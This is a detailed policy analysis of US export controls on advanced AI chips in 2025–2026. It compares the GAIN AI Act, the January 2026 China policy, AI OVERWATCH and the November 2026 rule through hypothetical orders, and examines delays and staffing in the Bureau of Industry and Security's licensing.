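Supporters argue that if a foundry can make only so many advanced chips, one sold in Shanghai is one that an American start-up cannot have. Senator Jim Banks, the bill's main sponsor, wanted to bar exports to adversaries whenever there was "a backlog or demand" at home. Microsoft also supported the bill, according to Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it*, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it. Microsoft had commercial reasons to be in favour, since it buys enormous numbers of chips and would probably have qualified as a trusted company.

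Nvidia replied in 2025 that it does not deprive American customers to serve the rest of the world. That September it said it had enough H100s and H200s to fill every order without delay. But in November, Jensen Huang announced with its quarterly results that cloud graphics processors were sold out. Both statements could be true, because a cloud company can have rented out all its chips while Nvidia still has older models to sell. Those unsold chips do little to help a start-up that needs to rent computing power at short notice.

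Neither side has produced a count of American orders delayed by sales to China. There is better reason to think Blackwells were scarce than to think H200s were. Whether an H200 sale hurts an American buyer therefore depends largely on whether the same factory capacity could have produced a Blackwell. TSMC makes both chips with closely related processes, so producing H200s plausibly takes some capacity away from Blackwells. The effect would be smaller if Nvidia were selling H200s it had already made.

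Even in a real shortage, the bill would have helped start-ups less than its supporters suggested. It would have barred officials from choosing among American buyers, so if Microsoft and a ten-person company wanted the same batch, Nvidia could have decided who got it. A start-up that rents chips would have had no purchase order to count as a backlog. A seller could also have ended a backlog by raising prices for everyone until fewer Americans wanted to buy.

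Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argues that the government should concentrate on clean energy for data centres, attracting AI engineers and promoting innovation. Electricity is the best example, since a company cannot use extra chips it has no power to run. But power shortages vary by location, and they don't show that every American buyer already has enough chips.

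By December 2026 Nvidia had accepted the principle, at least in general terms. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. He testified as Nvidia's chief executive, despite the resignation reported in November. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the senator's bill. Accepting a principle commits Nvidia to much less than signing a certification, because BIS could check a certification and punish violations.

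### The January 2026 policy on China

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 and AMD the MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government. A BIS rule in January 2026 combined a policy on exports to China with tests of whether US supply was sufficient.

Case-by-case review is available for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well within these limits, with a TPP of 15,832, the same as the H100's. The MI325X is only just within them, with a TPP of about 20,900. The GB300, at about 60,000, is far above the TPP limit.

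According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the exporter has to meet three conditions on supply. The sale must not delay any existing or new order from US customers for any of the exporter's advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. It must not divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for users in the United States. And exports of the product to China and Macau must not exceed half of what customers in the United States have received.

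The cap is based on all shipments to US customers since the product went on sale in the US. If American customers had received a million H200s, China could receive up to 500,000, or a third of the combined total. The cap rises as Americans buy more, but will level off when they move to newer chips. A chip made only for the Chinese market would have no US sales, so its cap would be zero.

BIS described the cap in two ways. The introduction to the rule compares quantities of the product shipped, while the regulatory text compares the total TPP of those shipments. Both versions set the same limit for a single model. If an exporter applied to sell several models together, the TPP version could let it ship fewer of the powerful ones and more of the weak ones, or the reverse.

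These conditions are stricter than GAIN AI's in some ways and weaker in others. The bill covered backlogs of comparable data-centre chips, whereas a delay to any of the exporter's advanced chips can count under the January policy. But BIS counts only orders for use inside the United States, while GAIN AI would have protected an American company buying for a data centre in Malaysia. American buyers also get no public notice and no right to intervene. They have to rely on the exporter's certification, which BIS says it will routinely check.

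The China-specific conditions concern security. The buyer must screen its customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places. An independent laboratory with US headquarters must run tests in the United States on a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter says. As Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced* (2026) explains, BIS still presumes denial for shipments to China from other countries. A chip made in Taiwan therefore has to pass through the United States to qualify.

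The same presumption of denial applies to Chinese companies abroad. BIS can review an application to supply H200s to a cloud company in Hangzhou case by case, but it would normally refuse an application to supply the same company's subsidiary in Malaysia. This is odd if the aim is to limit China's access to computing power, but it limits the more lenient policy to shipments that pass through an American laboratory.

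Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau press release that H200 sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". So far the conditions on US supply have mattered less than expected. Lawfare says China has both approved and throttled imports of the chips, and Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s.

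### Congress as a second licensing authority

The H200 decision led Representative Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, to introduce the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025. The bill would let Congress review certain chip sales much as it reviews arms exports. According to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025), the original text covered sales of any processor at least as capable as the H20 to adversaries. The administration would have to notify Congress, and Mast's committee and the Senate Banking Committee would have 30 days to review a licence and try to block it.

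Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* reported that the bill would also have ended existing licences and denied new ones until the administration submitted a new national security strategy. Like GAIN AI, it exempted trusted US companies.

Congress would probably get less than "veto power." It has reviewed foreign arms sales since 1976, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision without presenting a measure to the president. Blocking a sale therefore takes a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019 Congress passed resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, Trump vetoed them, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. If chip reviews work the same way, they will mainly delay and publicize sales, which could still deter a buyer that needs delivery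 by a certain date or doesn't want its name discussed in Congress.

| | GAIN AI (October 2025 House draft) | China policy (January 2026) | AI OVERWATCH (December 2026 accounts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | Companies from countries of concern | Buyers in China and Macau | Buyers in China and other countries of concern |
| Test of US supply | No current or foreseeable backlog | No delayed orders or diverted capacity; exports capped at half of US sales | None reported |
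| Other limits | Ordinary licence review | Security checks and US testing | Temporary Blackwell ban; 30-day review of other sales |
| Role of US customers | Can buy first | None | None |

Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026) reported, before the committee approved this bill, that Sacks opposed it too. Disputes over GAIN AI had largely been about how many chips Americans could get. With AI OVERWATCH, the argument shifted towards whether China should get any at all, and who should decide.

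### The defence bill in December 2026

In July 2026, Banks secured a place for AI OVERWATCH in the Senate's fiscal 2027 defence bill. By September, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). The measures then gained support after revelations about Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the smuggling scandal. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to include them.

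A senior House Republican released the negotiated text of the defense bill on 8 December (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). It contains three chip measures, but GAIN AI is not one of them. The three are AI OVERWATCH; the Chip Security Act, which is meant to help track chips after export; and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict more sales of chip-making equipment to China.

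Chris McGuire, a former official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the text would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Faisal wrote a few days before the release that the ban would also cover other countries of concern, and that Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Under these terms, an exporter could not sell Blackwell chips to China even if it had no unfilled American orders. H200 sales could continue under the January policy, but exporters would have to wait for the congressional review as well as for BIS.

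McGuire also said the bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. BIS already restricts the supply of chips to data centres that serve Chinese companies, so the effect will depend on whether the final law regulates the rental of computing power. The bill would at least make it harder for a later administration to drop remote-access controls.

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, which gives these measures a much better chance than they would have alone. When the text came out, the House was expected to vote as early as that week. The Senate would then have to pass the same text and the president would have to sign it.

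## How would the same orders fare under each system?

Three hypothetical orders show how much the outcome depends on the system. A Brazilian university wants 800 GB300s, a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, wants 5,000, and a British company wants 250,000 for a site in Britain. The Johor data centre has a Malaysian owner at first and then an American one.

The comparison treats each system as if it were fully in force, though only the November 2026 rule is. The chips come from a server maker in Taiwan. The buyers own no other AI chips and, unless the text says otherwise, have no Chinese owners or customers.

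### How large are the orders?

Nvidia lists 1,080 petaflops of dense 4-bit performance for its DGX GB300 system, which contains 72 of the chips. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, so in trillions:

1,080,000 ÷ 72 = 15,000 per chip

TPP = 15,000 × 4 = 60,000

One GB300 therefore counts for about 3.8 H100s, which have a TPP of 15,832 each. The three orders come to:

800 × 60,000 = 48 million TPP ≈ 3,030 H100s

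5,000 × 60,000 = 300 million TPP ≈ 18,950 H100s

250,000 × 60,000 = 15 billion TPP ≈ 947,000 H100s

The name "GB300" can cause confusion. Verda's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* (2026), a cloud vendor's guide, explains that a Blackwell "superchip" combines one ordinary processor with two AI chips. The figures here count single AI chips, so if the university's purchase order meant 800 superchips, the university would get 1,600 AI chips and the TPP would double.

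The main limits convert as follows:

| Limit | TPP | H100s | GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 small-order allowance, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 448 |
| 2025 country limit | 790 million | 49,900 | 13,170 |
| 2025 country limit after a government agreement | 1,580 million | 99,800 | 26,330 |
| 2025 national validated end user, by the end of 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 84,400 |
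| Early 2026 draft, lowest step | 60 million | 3,790 | 1,000 |
| Early 2026 draft, start of the top step | 12 billion | 758,000 | 200,000 |
| November 2026 data-centre threshold | 12 million | 758 | 200 |

Limits set in TPP allow fewer chips as chips become more powerful. Perkins Coie's law firm alert *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equated the country limit with "roughly 50,000 high-end AI GPUs", but the same limit would cover only about 13,000 GB300s. If Nvidia's next chip were twice as powerful as the GB300, the country limit would fall to about 6,600 chips and the November threshold to 100.

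A limit set in chips, by contrast, allows more computing power as chips improve. A step of 1,000 chips would allow 60 million TPP in GB300s but 120 million in chips twice as powerful. It is unclear whether this would have happened under the early 2026 draft, because press accounts describe its steps in GB300s "or equivalent". A fixed formula for equivalence would have made them TPP limits in effect.

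### 800 chips for a Brazilian university

Under the January 2025 tiers, the order would have been nearly twice the small-order allowance, so the exporter would have had to apply for a licence and attach the purchase order. BIS would have presumed approval, since the order would have used only 6% of Brazil's limit. The Brazilian government would not have had to do anything. The main obstacle would have been other Brazilian buyers using up the limit first.

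The allowance reset each calendar year, so the university could also have avoided the application by buying 448 chips in December and the other 352 in January. According to *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025), the exception covered exports and re-exports. Sales inside a country are a separate category, so the university would probably have had to buy from a supplier abroad instead of a distributor in São Paulo.

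The early 2026 draft would have put the order in its lowest step, with a simple review and no role for the Brazilian government. The exporter may not have needed a licence. But if the reported licence exemption meant the chips could not be linked, a university that wanted to train one model on all 800 might have preferred a licence.

Under the November 2026 rule, the exporter has to apply for a licence because Brazil is on the list. This applies to orders of any size, even one for eight chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires exporters to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from Macau or the arms-embargoed countries. The outcome is hard to predict because the bureau's summary does not give a review policy for the five countries.

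The data-centre control could also apply if the university's research partnerships gave Chinese organisations access to more than 200 of its chips, a quarter of the total. The bureau's summary refers to "companies", but its longer explanation refers to an "entity", which could include a Chinese university.

### 5,000 chips for a Malaysian-owned data centre

The Johor order would have used 38% of Malaysia's 2025 limit. Malaysia could have received only two orders of this size on ordinary licences, or five if its government had reached an agreement with Washington. The exporter would have applied for a licence for each order, and BIS would have presumed approval as long as enough of the limit remained.

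The owner could instead have sought national validated end-user status. Even in early 2025, a company with that status could have held more than twice the amount in this order. But the owner would have had to meet the security standards, and the Malaysian government would have needed an arrangement with the United States. A company planning several such data centres would have had good reason to press its government for such an arrangement.

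Under the early 2026 draft, the owner would have needed preclearance and the exporter a licence. Press accounts disagree on whether an order of this size would also have required assurances from the Malaysian government. If so, that government could have blocked the sale by withholding them.

The November 2026 rule requires the exporter to get a licence from BIS. The Malaysian government has no formal part in the decision, and BIS could refuse because of the risk of diversion. As with the Brazilian order, the review policy is uncertain.

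### The same data centre with an American owner

An American company with universal validated end-user status could have bought the chips under the 2025 tiers without a licence. However, it could have kept no more than 7% of its total AI computing power in Malaysia:

300 million ÷ 0.07 ≈ 4.3 billion TPP ≈ 71,400 GB300s

Microsoft or Google could easily have met that condition, but many smaller American cloud companies could not have, so their suppliers would have had to apply for an ordinary licence. *The Parting Blow*, an alert from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, says BIS would have presumed approval for any recipient whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in the allied group. It describes the country limit as applying to "all other destinations", so an American owner could probably have bought the chips even after Malaysian companies had used up Malaysia's limit.

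This case is least clear under the early 2026 draft, which may or may not have required American companies to get permits for their own data centres abroad. If it did, the order would have gone through preclearance and licensing like the Malaysian one. Any assurances would presumably have had to come from Malaysia as the host, since the US government would have been the one requesting them.

Under the November 2026 rule, this order needs no licence as long as the supplier files the required reports. But the supplier would need a licence under the data-centre control if it knew that more than 200 of the 5,000 chips, or 4%, would serve Chinese companies. The American owner would also need a licence to sell the servers to a Malaysian company later, because the five-country requirement covers transfers inside Malaysia.

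### 250,000 chips for a British company

This is by far the largest order, yet it would have faced the lightest rules under the 2025 tiers. Both the company and its site are in Britain, so the company could have bought any number of chips without a licence. It would have had to sign the certificate on resale and rental, but the British government would have had no part in the sale.

Under the early 2026 draft, this order would have been the hardest to complete. The company would have needed preclearance, the exporter would have needed a licence, and the British government would have had to make security commitments. It is uncertain whether investment in the United States would have been compulsory or an alternative to security guarantees. If it was compulsory, the sale could have failed because the company had too little money or the two governments could not agree.

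Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reports that recent licences for the United Arab Emirates required a dollar of investment in American AI infrastructure for every dollar spent on AI at home. Under the same terms, the British company would have had to raise about twice as much capital, perhaps for a project it did not want. It would also have owned a share of an American data centre that could earn money, so the article overstates the cost when it argues that these terms would make chips twice as expensive elsewhere. The company could have avoided the top step by cutting its order to 199,000 chips.

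The November 2026 rule normally requires no licence for this order. But the threshold of 200 chips is only 0.08% of the total, and a large cloud company could exceed it with a single Chinese customer. If the British site is one data centre or a set of linked ones, the supplier would apparently need a licence for the whole order, not just the chips the customer rents. BIS would review the application case by case.

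Building the chips into British-made servers would not avoid the control. Morrison Foerster explains that companies cannot rely on the de minimis rule, which exempts some foreign products with little US content, if they know the chips are going to a prohibited use. The company could limit Chinese customers to 200 chips in total, turn them away, or serve them from a separate data centre not linked to the main one. Only the last option would let it rent them more than 200 chips without bringing the main site under the control, and the supplier of the separate data centre would still need a licence.

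### Would the GAIN AI Act have affected any of them?

Under the Senate bill, exporters would probably not have had to offer chips ordered by buyers in Brazil, Malaysia or Britain to American buyers first. Like the House draft, the bill applied only to buyers tied to a country of concern. Brookings counts about two dozen such countries, and these three are not among them. No foreign government would have had to act, but exporters would still have needed any licence required under other rules.

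The American owner in Johor might even have benefited from the bill's exemption for trusted American companies. But the House version appears to contain a drafting mistake, so it is unclear whether the exemption would have removed the Malaysian licence requirement.

If the Johor data centre had a Chinese parent company, the House bill would have required the exporter to offer the 5,000 chips to American buyers first.

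The Senate text of September 2025 makes the outcome of all three orders somewhat uncertain. It called for denying licences for the most advanced chips without naming destinations, and a GB300 has more than 12 times the TPP threshold. The same text in the Congressional Record dealt with Country Groups A:4, A:5 and A:6 separately from countries of concern. Britain, unlike Malaysia, is in one of those groups, so their orders might have been treated differently.

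### The results compared

| Order | January 2025 tiers | Early 2026 draft | November 2026 rule | GAIN AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian university, 800 | Licence; approval presumed within Brazil's limit | Simple review; **uncertain** whether a licence is needed | Licence; review policy **uncertain** | No licence under the later bills; September text **uncertain** |
| Johor, Malaysian owner, 5,000 | Licence within Malaysia's limit, or validated end-user status | Preclearance and licence; Malaysian assurances **uncertain** | Licence; review policy **uncertain** | Same as for Brazil |
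| Johor, American owner, 5,000 | Validated end-user status, or licence with approval presumed | **Uncertain** whether a permit is needed | No licence if the supplier reports | Same as for Brazil; effect of the "trusted" exemption **uncertain** |
| British company, 250,000 | No licence; buyer signs a certificate | Preclearance, licence and British commitments; compulsory investment **uncertain** | No licence | Same as for Brazil |

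The November 2026 column assumes that no more than 200 GB300s serve Chinese or other restricted companies.

The country matters most under the 2025 tiers and the November 2026 rule. If the university were in India instead of Brazil, the exporter would still have needed a licence under the tiers but would not need one now. Under the early 2026 draft, moving the university would have changed little.

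The two Johor cases are treated differently only because their owners differ. The difference is sharpest under the November 2026 rule, which requires the Malaysian owner's supplier to get a licence but the American owner's supplier only to report. Under GAIN AI, a Chinese parent company would have mattered wherever the data centre was.

Under the early 2026 draft, an order's treatment would have depended mostly on its size, which is why a close ally's company would have faced the heaviest demands. Under the 2025 tiers, size mattered for Brazil and Malaysia but not for Britain. Under the November 2026 rule, a larger order does not change the five-country requirement, but it lets a data centre pass the threshold more easily with a small share of its business.

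The data centre's customers matter most under the November 2026 rule, which can require a licence even in Britain if there is a rental contract with a Chinese company. The 2025 certificate also restricted rentals, but only for training the most advanced models. GAIN AI's requirements depended on who received the chips, so a Malaysian data centre could probably have rented all 5,000 to a Chinese company without American buyers getting the first chance to buy them.

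## Can the licensing agency and exporters handle the caseload?

Under the November 2026 rule, a server maker cannot send even eight chips to a Brazilian university until BIS grants a licence. BIS can probably absorb the extra applications for five countries, though a licence requirement for every country would have been far harder to run. It has been much worse at deciding applications by a predictable date, which exporters need to book factory capacity and promise delivery.

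### From application to licence

Once an exporter files an application online, BIS has nine calendar days for a first review, according to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a study based on an early 2026 survey of exporters. BIS can then refer the application to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which have 30 days to respond. Each department recommends approving the application, denying it or returning it without action, as GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) explains.

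If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee and then, if necessary, to the more senior Advisory Committee on Export Policy. A department that still objects can appeal to a cabinet-level board and finally to the president.

BIS has to decide an application or refer it to the president within 90 days of registering it, not counting a few kinds of delay, such as the time an exporter takes to answer a question. If BIS misses the deadline, the exporter has grounds to complain but still can't ship without a licence.

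The departments don't always have the same information. GAO found that BIS keeps its background reports on foreign buyers on a classified website that few Defense and Energy staff could open, and that Energy officials did not always know a report existed. Some reviewers had recommended denial just to start the dispute process, because agencies share more information at that stage. For a sale to Singapore or Malaysia, U.S. officials mainly want to know who is behind the buyer, so a routine application could turn into a dispute only because a reviewer can't see the background report.

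Licences often carry conditions, and the departments have disagreed about those too. Defense officials gave GAO seven examples of licences from which BIS had removed conditions that the Operating Committee had agreed on. BIS acknowledged five of these and said the conditions either repeated promises by the exporter or did not apply to the sale. Even if BIS was right about all five, it had not told the Defense Department, whose staff found out only when they looked up old licences as precedents. Unnoticed removals matter more under country-by-country approval, which relies on conditions to make risky sales acceptable.

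BIS can also check buyers in person. It completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before shipment, about one for every 565 applications BIS processed in the calendar year, and the rest took place after delivery. Officers posted to US embassies and consulates did about 88% of the checks, though BIS does not give the number of officers alongside these figures. The total covers everything BIS controls, including firearms and machine tools, so AI data centres were only part of it.

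### How much capacity does BIS have?

| | 2013 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 | About 30,500 |
| Average processing time | Not given | 38 days | 62 days |
| Positions in licensing and rule-writing | 217 | 218 (2024 figure) | About 175 (estimate, after departures) |
| Checks on buyers | 1,033 | 1,509 | 1,840 |

Export Administration, the unit that reviews applications and writes rules, barely grew in the decade to 2024, although applications rose by half, and it has since shrunk. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg report carried by Transport Topics in April 2026, found that nearly a fifth of the unit's 218 employees had left. Ten of its 12 most senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025, and the director responsible for semiconductor licensing was among those who had left. BIS as a whole had lost 101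 people, or 19% of its staff, since 2024.

Money is less of a problem than it was. Going by GAO's figures, BIS had a budget of about $190 million in fiscal 2024, roughly double the 2013 amount, and it secured a further 23% increase for fiscal 2026. But most of the new money is for enforcement jobs, which don't shorten the queue for licences.

### The backlog of 2025

Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025) reported that BIS put licence applications on hold in February 2025, soon after the change of administration. The hold was supposed to be short, but by August BIS had paused and resumed processing several times, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025), and a former official complained that staff cuts had left licensing almost "stagnant". The shipping news site Marine Link reported that one US official considered the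 backlog the longest in more than three decades.

A 43-day government shutdown that autumn made matters worse. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg told clients that BIS would prioritize applications urgently needed for national security or to protect life and property. Ordinary commercial chip orders would not have qualified for priority.

BIS nevertheless told Congress that it had processed licences "expeditiously" in 2025, since the 62-day average was well below 90 days. Critics compare that average with 38 days in fiscal 2023, as Senator Elizabeth Warren did in a July 2026 letter blaming the current leadership for the delays (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). But BIS put the average for 2024 at 60 days. If it calculated all three figures the same way, most of the slowdown came before the pause and the staff losses.

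The backlog may still have been real, because the average covers only applications that BIS has finished processing and leaves out any stuck in the queue. If BIS decides nine applications in 30 days each and leaves a tenth on hold for a year, the average stays at 30 days until it decides the tenth.

Surveys of exporters show longer waits. In the CSIS survey, 56% of respondents reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and only 22% reported averages within the legal limit. The survey had just 31 substantive responses, mostly from large semiconductor companies, and companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. Many respondents also sell to China, where reviews are slower. The median for the seven that did not list China as a main market was still 135 days, but seven companies are too few for a firm conclusion about the rest of the world.

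The Semiconductor Industry Association says its members waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licences to export to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain. This figure is more useful for judging the five-country rule. Sales to allies should have been among the easier to approve, although a person familiar with BIS told Bloomberg that chip exports to allies need a licence only if the goods could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a US blacklist.

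Staff numbers do not fully explain the delays. BIS processed about 174 applications per licensing and rule-writing position in 2023, and about the same number per remaining employee in 2025. New employees may take longer on each case than the veterans they replaced, but Bloomberg's sources also described a bottleneck involving Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS. He reportedly insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. BIS handles more than a hundred a day, and reviewing a hundred at three minutes each would take five hours. The person familiar with BIS denied that closer control had caused a backlog, and pointed to the shutdown and a 15% fall in applications.

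Complaints continued in 2026. In an August survey by the US-China Business Council (2026), a trade group, 66% of companies had applications pending for at least three months, and 31% had been waiting for one to two years. Its members trade with China, so they probably face longer delays than a Brazilian buyer would. Warren also asked whether the two dispute committees were still meeting regularly. If they aren't, departments have nowhere to settle disagreements over an application.

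### How much work would the new rules add?

There is no official count of the chip applications that exporters will file for the five named countries, so the figures below are rough estimates. They assume 50 to 200 orders a year that need a licence for each of the five countries. For a worldwide permit, they assume an average of 20 to 70 orders for each of about 150 countries where exports did not already require one.

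| Estimate | Extra applications a year | Share of the 2025 total |
|---|---|---|
| Five countries | 250–1,000 | 0.8–3.3% |
| Worldwide permit | 3,000–10,500 | 10–34% |

Chip applications will probably take longer to review than the average application because officials have to investigate the buyer's owners and customers. If they take five times as long, applications for the five countries would increase the workload by 4% to 16%. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) reports that BIS will review these applications case by case, which would keep officers from approving most of them with little scrutiny. The rule's own summary does not confirm that BIS will review them this way.

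BIS could manage that with competent staff and clear instructions. By the upper estimate, a worldwide permit would have brought the total to about 41,000 applications a year, more than BIS processed in 2023 with a larger staff. The simple review planned for small orders would have helped, but someone would still have had to check for large orders split into small ones.

The data-centre control also adds to the caseload. Operators that already serve Chinese companies need licences by February 2027, so many of them will apply within the same few weeks. A normal 62-day review would use up most of the 90 days allowed.

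### What do exporters have to find out?

The ownership checks that the Bureau of Industry and Security requires can be laborious. For example, a data centre in Johor might belong to a Singapore holding company owned by three investment funds. If one fund manages money for Chinese investors, the supplier has to find out whether those investors own or control part of the business. A company register may list the funds but not their investors. Ownership or control can also change between the application and the last delivery.

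Sales through distributors are harder to track. An earlier CSIS paper on the 2025 rules noted that exporters generally cannot see whether a customer passes its chips on. The five-country rule covers transfers inside each country, so a Taiwanese supplier selling to a distributor in Penang should ask for the final buyer's name before applying for a license. The distributor may not want to share the name, because the supplier could then sell directly to that buyer next time.

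Server assembly creates a similar problem. An assembler may receive one shipment of chips and build them into machines for several buyers. To show where each chip went, the assembler has to match each chip's serial number to a server and each server to a delivery. A large manufacturer may already keep such records for warranty claims, but a small reseller may have only invoices.

The terms also vary by country. A supplier to the UAE checks whether every recipient is on a published list, while a supplier to Thailand checks where its customer's parent company is headquartered. A company that assembles servers in Penang for a Thai buyer needs Malaysia's own export permit as well as any US licence. Staff who know the rules for one country cannot safely apply them to orders for another.

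Even exempt sales involve paperwork. EconoTimes notes that the exception for commercial recommender systems, like the one for American-owned sites, comes with reporting requirements. If fifty suppliers filed monthly, BIS would have 600 reports a year to read, and the reports are unlikely to stop a diverted shipment if no one reads them.

Official estimates understate the work of applying for a license. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eased its policy on H200 sales to China, it assumed that an application form takes 29.7 minutes to complete. The 100 extra applications it expected would therefore take 49.5 hours, although BIS put the total at 28.3. Neither total includes the weeks it can take to collect sales data, screen customers and arrange a laboratory test.

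Large exporters can spread these costs over many orders, but a small server maker may stop selling to the five countries instead. In the CSIS survey, 94% of respondents had full-time compliance staff and 40% had hired outside consultants or lawyers to help obtain licences. Several had hired law firms with personal connections at BIS just to learn the status of an application.

### What would a 90-day delay cost?

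Suppose the Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor orders 5,000 GB300s, and the licence arrives 90 days later than planned. Assume that each chip costs $50,000 with its share of the server, so the order is worth $250 million. If the supplier has already built the servers with money borrowed at 8% a year, the extra interest is:

$250 million × 0.08 × 90 ÷ 365 ≈ $4.9 million

That is about 2% of the order, before storage and insurance. The data centre could lose more. If it had expected to rent out 70% of the chips' time at $3 per chip per hour, the missing income is:

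5,000 × $3 × 24 × 90 × 0.7 ≈ $22.7 million

The data centre saves some electricity while it waits. It may recover some of the lost income by running the chips for three months longer at the end of their life, but newer chips will probably have lowered rental prices by then. The data centre may also have to pay for a finished building and a power connection that it cannot yet use.

The supplier can avoid most of its own loss by selling the servers to an American buyer, which leaves it with no stock to finance. But the Johor customer then goes to the back of the queue and may wait for another production run as well as for the licence. An uncertain date can therefore do more damage than a long wait. A supplier that knows a review takes 120 days can order the chips 120 days before it needs them. If the answer might come after 40 days or 300, the supplier has to choose between idle stock and a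 late delivery.

In the CSIS survey, 54% of exporters reported losing sales or contracts because of licensing delays, and 85% now allow for such delays when they plan sales. Of those who gave a figure, 76% reported having more than $10 million in exports held up. One put the value at $6.5 billion, which CSIS treated as an outlier that might reflect a whole product line. Most respondents also said foreign competitors offer comparable products, but that is less true of the best AI chips than of semiconductors in general.

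### The computer controls of the 1990s

The United States faced a similar problem with high-performance computers. In 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers. Most close allies could buy computers of any speed without a licence, while embargoed countries could buy almost none. The third tier included China, India and Russia. Whether a sale there needed a licence depended on the computer's speed and whether the buyer was civilian or military.

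Exporters had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was civilian, and some American computers ended up at Russian nuclear weapons laboratories without a licence. Congress responded in 1997 by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department ten days before sending a third-tier country any computer above a certain speed. The exporter had to apply for a licence only if an agency objected in that time. Commerce also had to visit every such computer after delivery.

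GAO reported in 1998 that the visits could help detect or deter the physical diversion of a computer but could not verify how the buyer used it. Some governments, including China's, had also restricted the visits. Use is also hard to verify in data centres today, because counting the servers does not show who rents them.

As ordinary business computers became faster, more of them crossed the limit and needed a notice and a visit. The president raised the limits several times, but each change had to wait for Congress to review it. Visits were required regardless of risk, so an officer checking a bank's new server had less time for a suspicious buyer. The data-centre threshold of November 2026 could become outdated in the same way.

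In December 2000 GAO called the system ineffective, largely because a buyer could match a controlled computer by linking many weaker, uncontrolled ones. That criticism applies less to AI chips, which need fast connections and a lot of power to work together, and current rules count linked data centres as one. The more useful lesson is that advance notice gave officials a chance to stop a sale and gave the exporter a date by which it would know whether the sale could go ahead. Under a licence requirement, the exporter keeps waiting if officials do nothing.

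### Would the proposed remedies work?

CSIS recommends hiring more licensing officers, especially people who understand semiconductors. BIS planned to add 100 staff by July 2026, though most of its new money was for enforcement. GAO also wants a long-term staffing plan, which BIS last attempted in 2016. New officers would help with complicated chip applications once they had some experience, but they cannot clear a queue if finished cases wait for approval from the under secretary. CSIS also suggests letting career staff decide more of the routine cases, a change that would cost little and could take effect much sooner.

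Published figures would make delays harder to deny. A bipartisan House bill introduced in April 2026 would require quarterly reports on the number of applications on hold and the average and median processing times by country, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket. The UK government's *Strategic export controls commentary* already gives more detail than an annual average. In the first quarter of 2026, Britain completed 66% of individual applications in its newer licensing system within 20 working days and 92% within 60. The British caseload is smaller and includes different goods, so this does not prove that BIS could match those times.

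Fees could pay for more officers, but current law bars BIS from charging for applications. A flat fee of $1,000 would raise about $30 million a year and weigh most heavily on small exporters. A charge of 0.1% on large chip orders would be fairer, and would raise $250,000 from the Johor sale. Congress would have to let BIS keep the money. But a bureau that depended on licence fees would have less reason to drop licence requirements it no longer needed.

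Exemptions reduce the caseload more directly. *BIS Seeing Impact of Reduced Licensing Requirements for Australia, UK, Official Says* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) reported that applications for the two countries fell by about half after BIS relaxed defence-related licensing for them. Pre-approving individual buyers could have a similar effect in the five countries, where a few data-centre companies probably place many of the large orders. If vetting a company takes as much work as ten licences, BIS saves time from the eleventh order onwards. But BIS revoked pre-approved status for several chip plants in China in 2025, so a buyer could pass the vetting and later lose its exemption.

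Standard terms would help both the agency and exporters. Tom's Hardware attributes part of the delay in Gulf licences to investment conditions that officials had to negotiate case by case. Nazak Nikakhtar, a trade lawyer and former acting head of BIS, defended the Gulf approach as stricter than country-wide limits. She may be right about the largest projects, where tailored safeguards can justify months of work, but such safeguards are hard to justify for an order of 800 chips.

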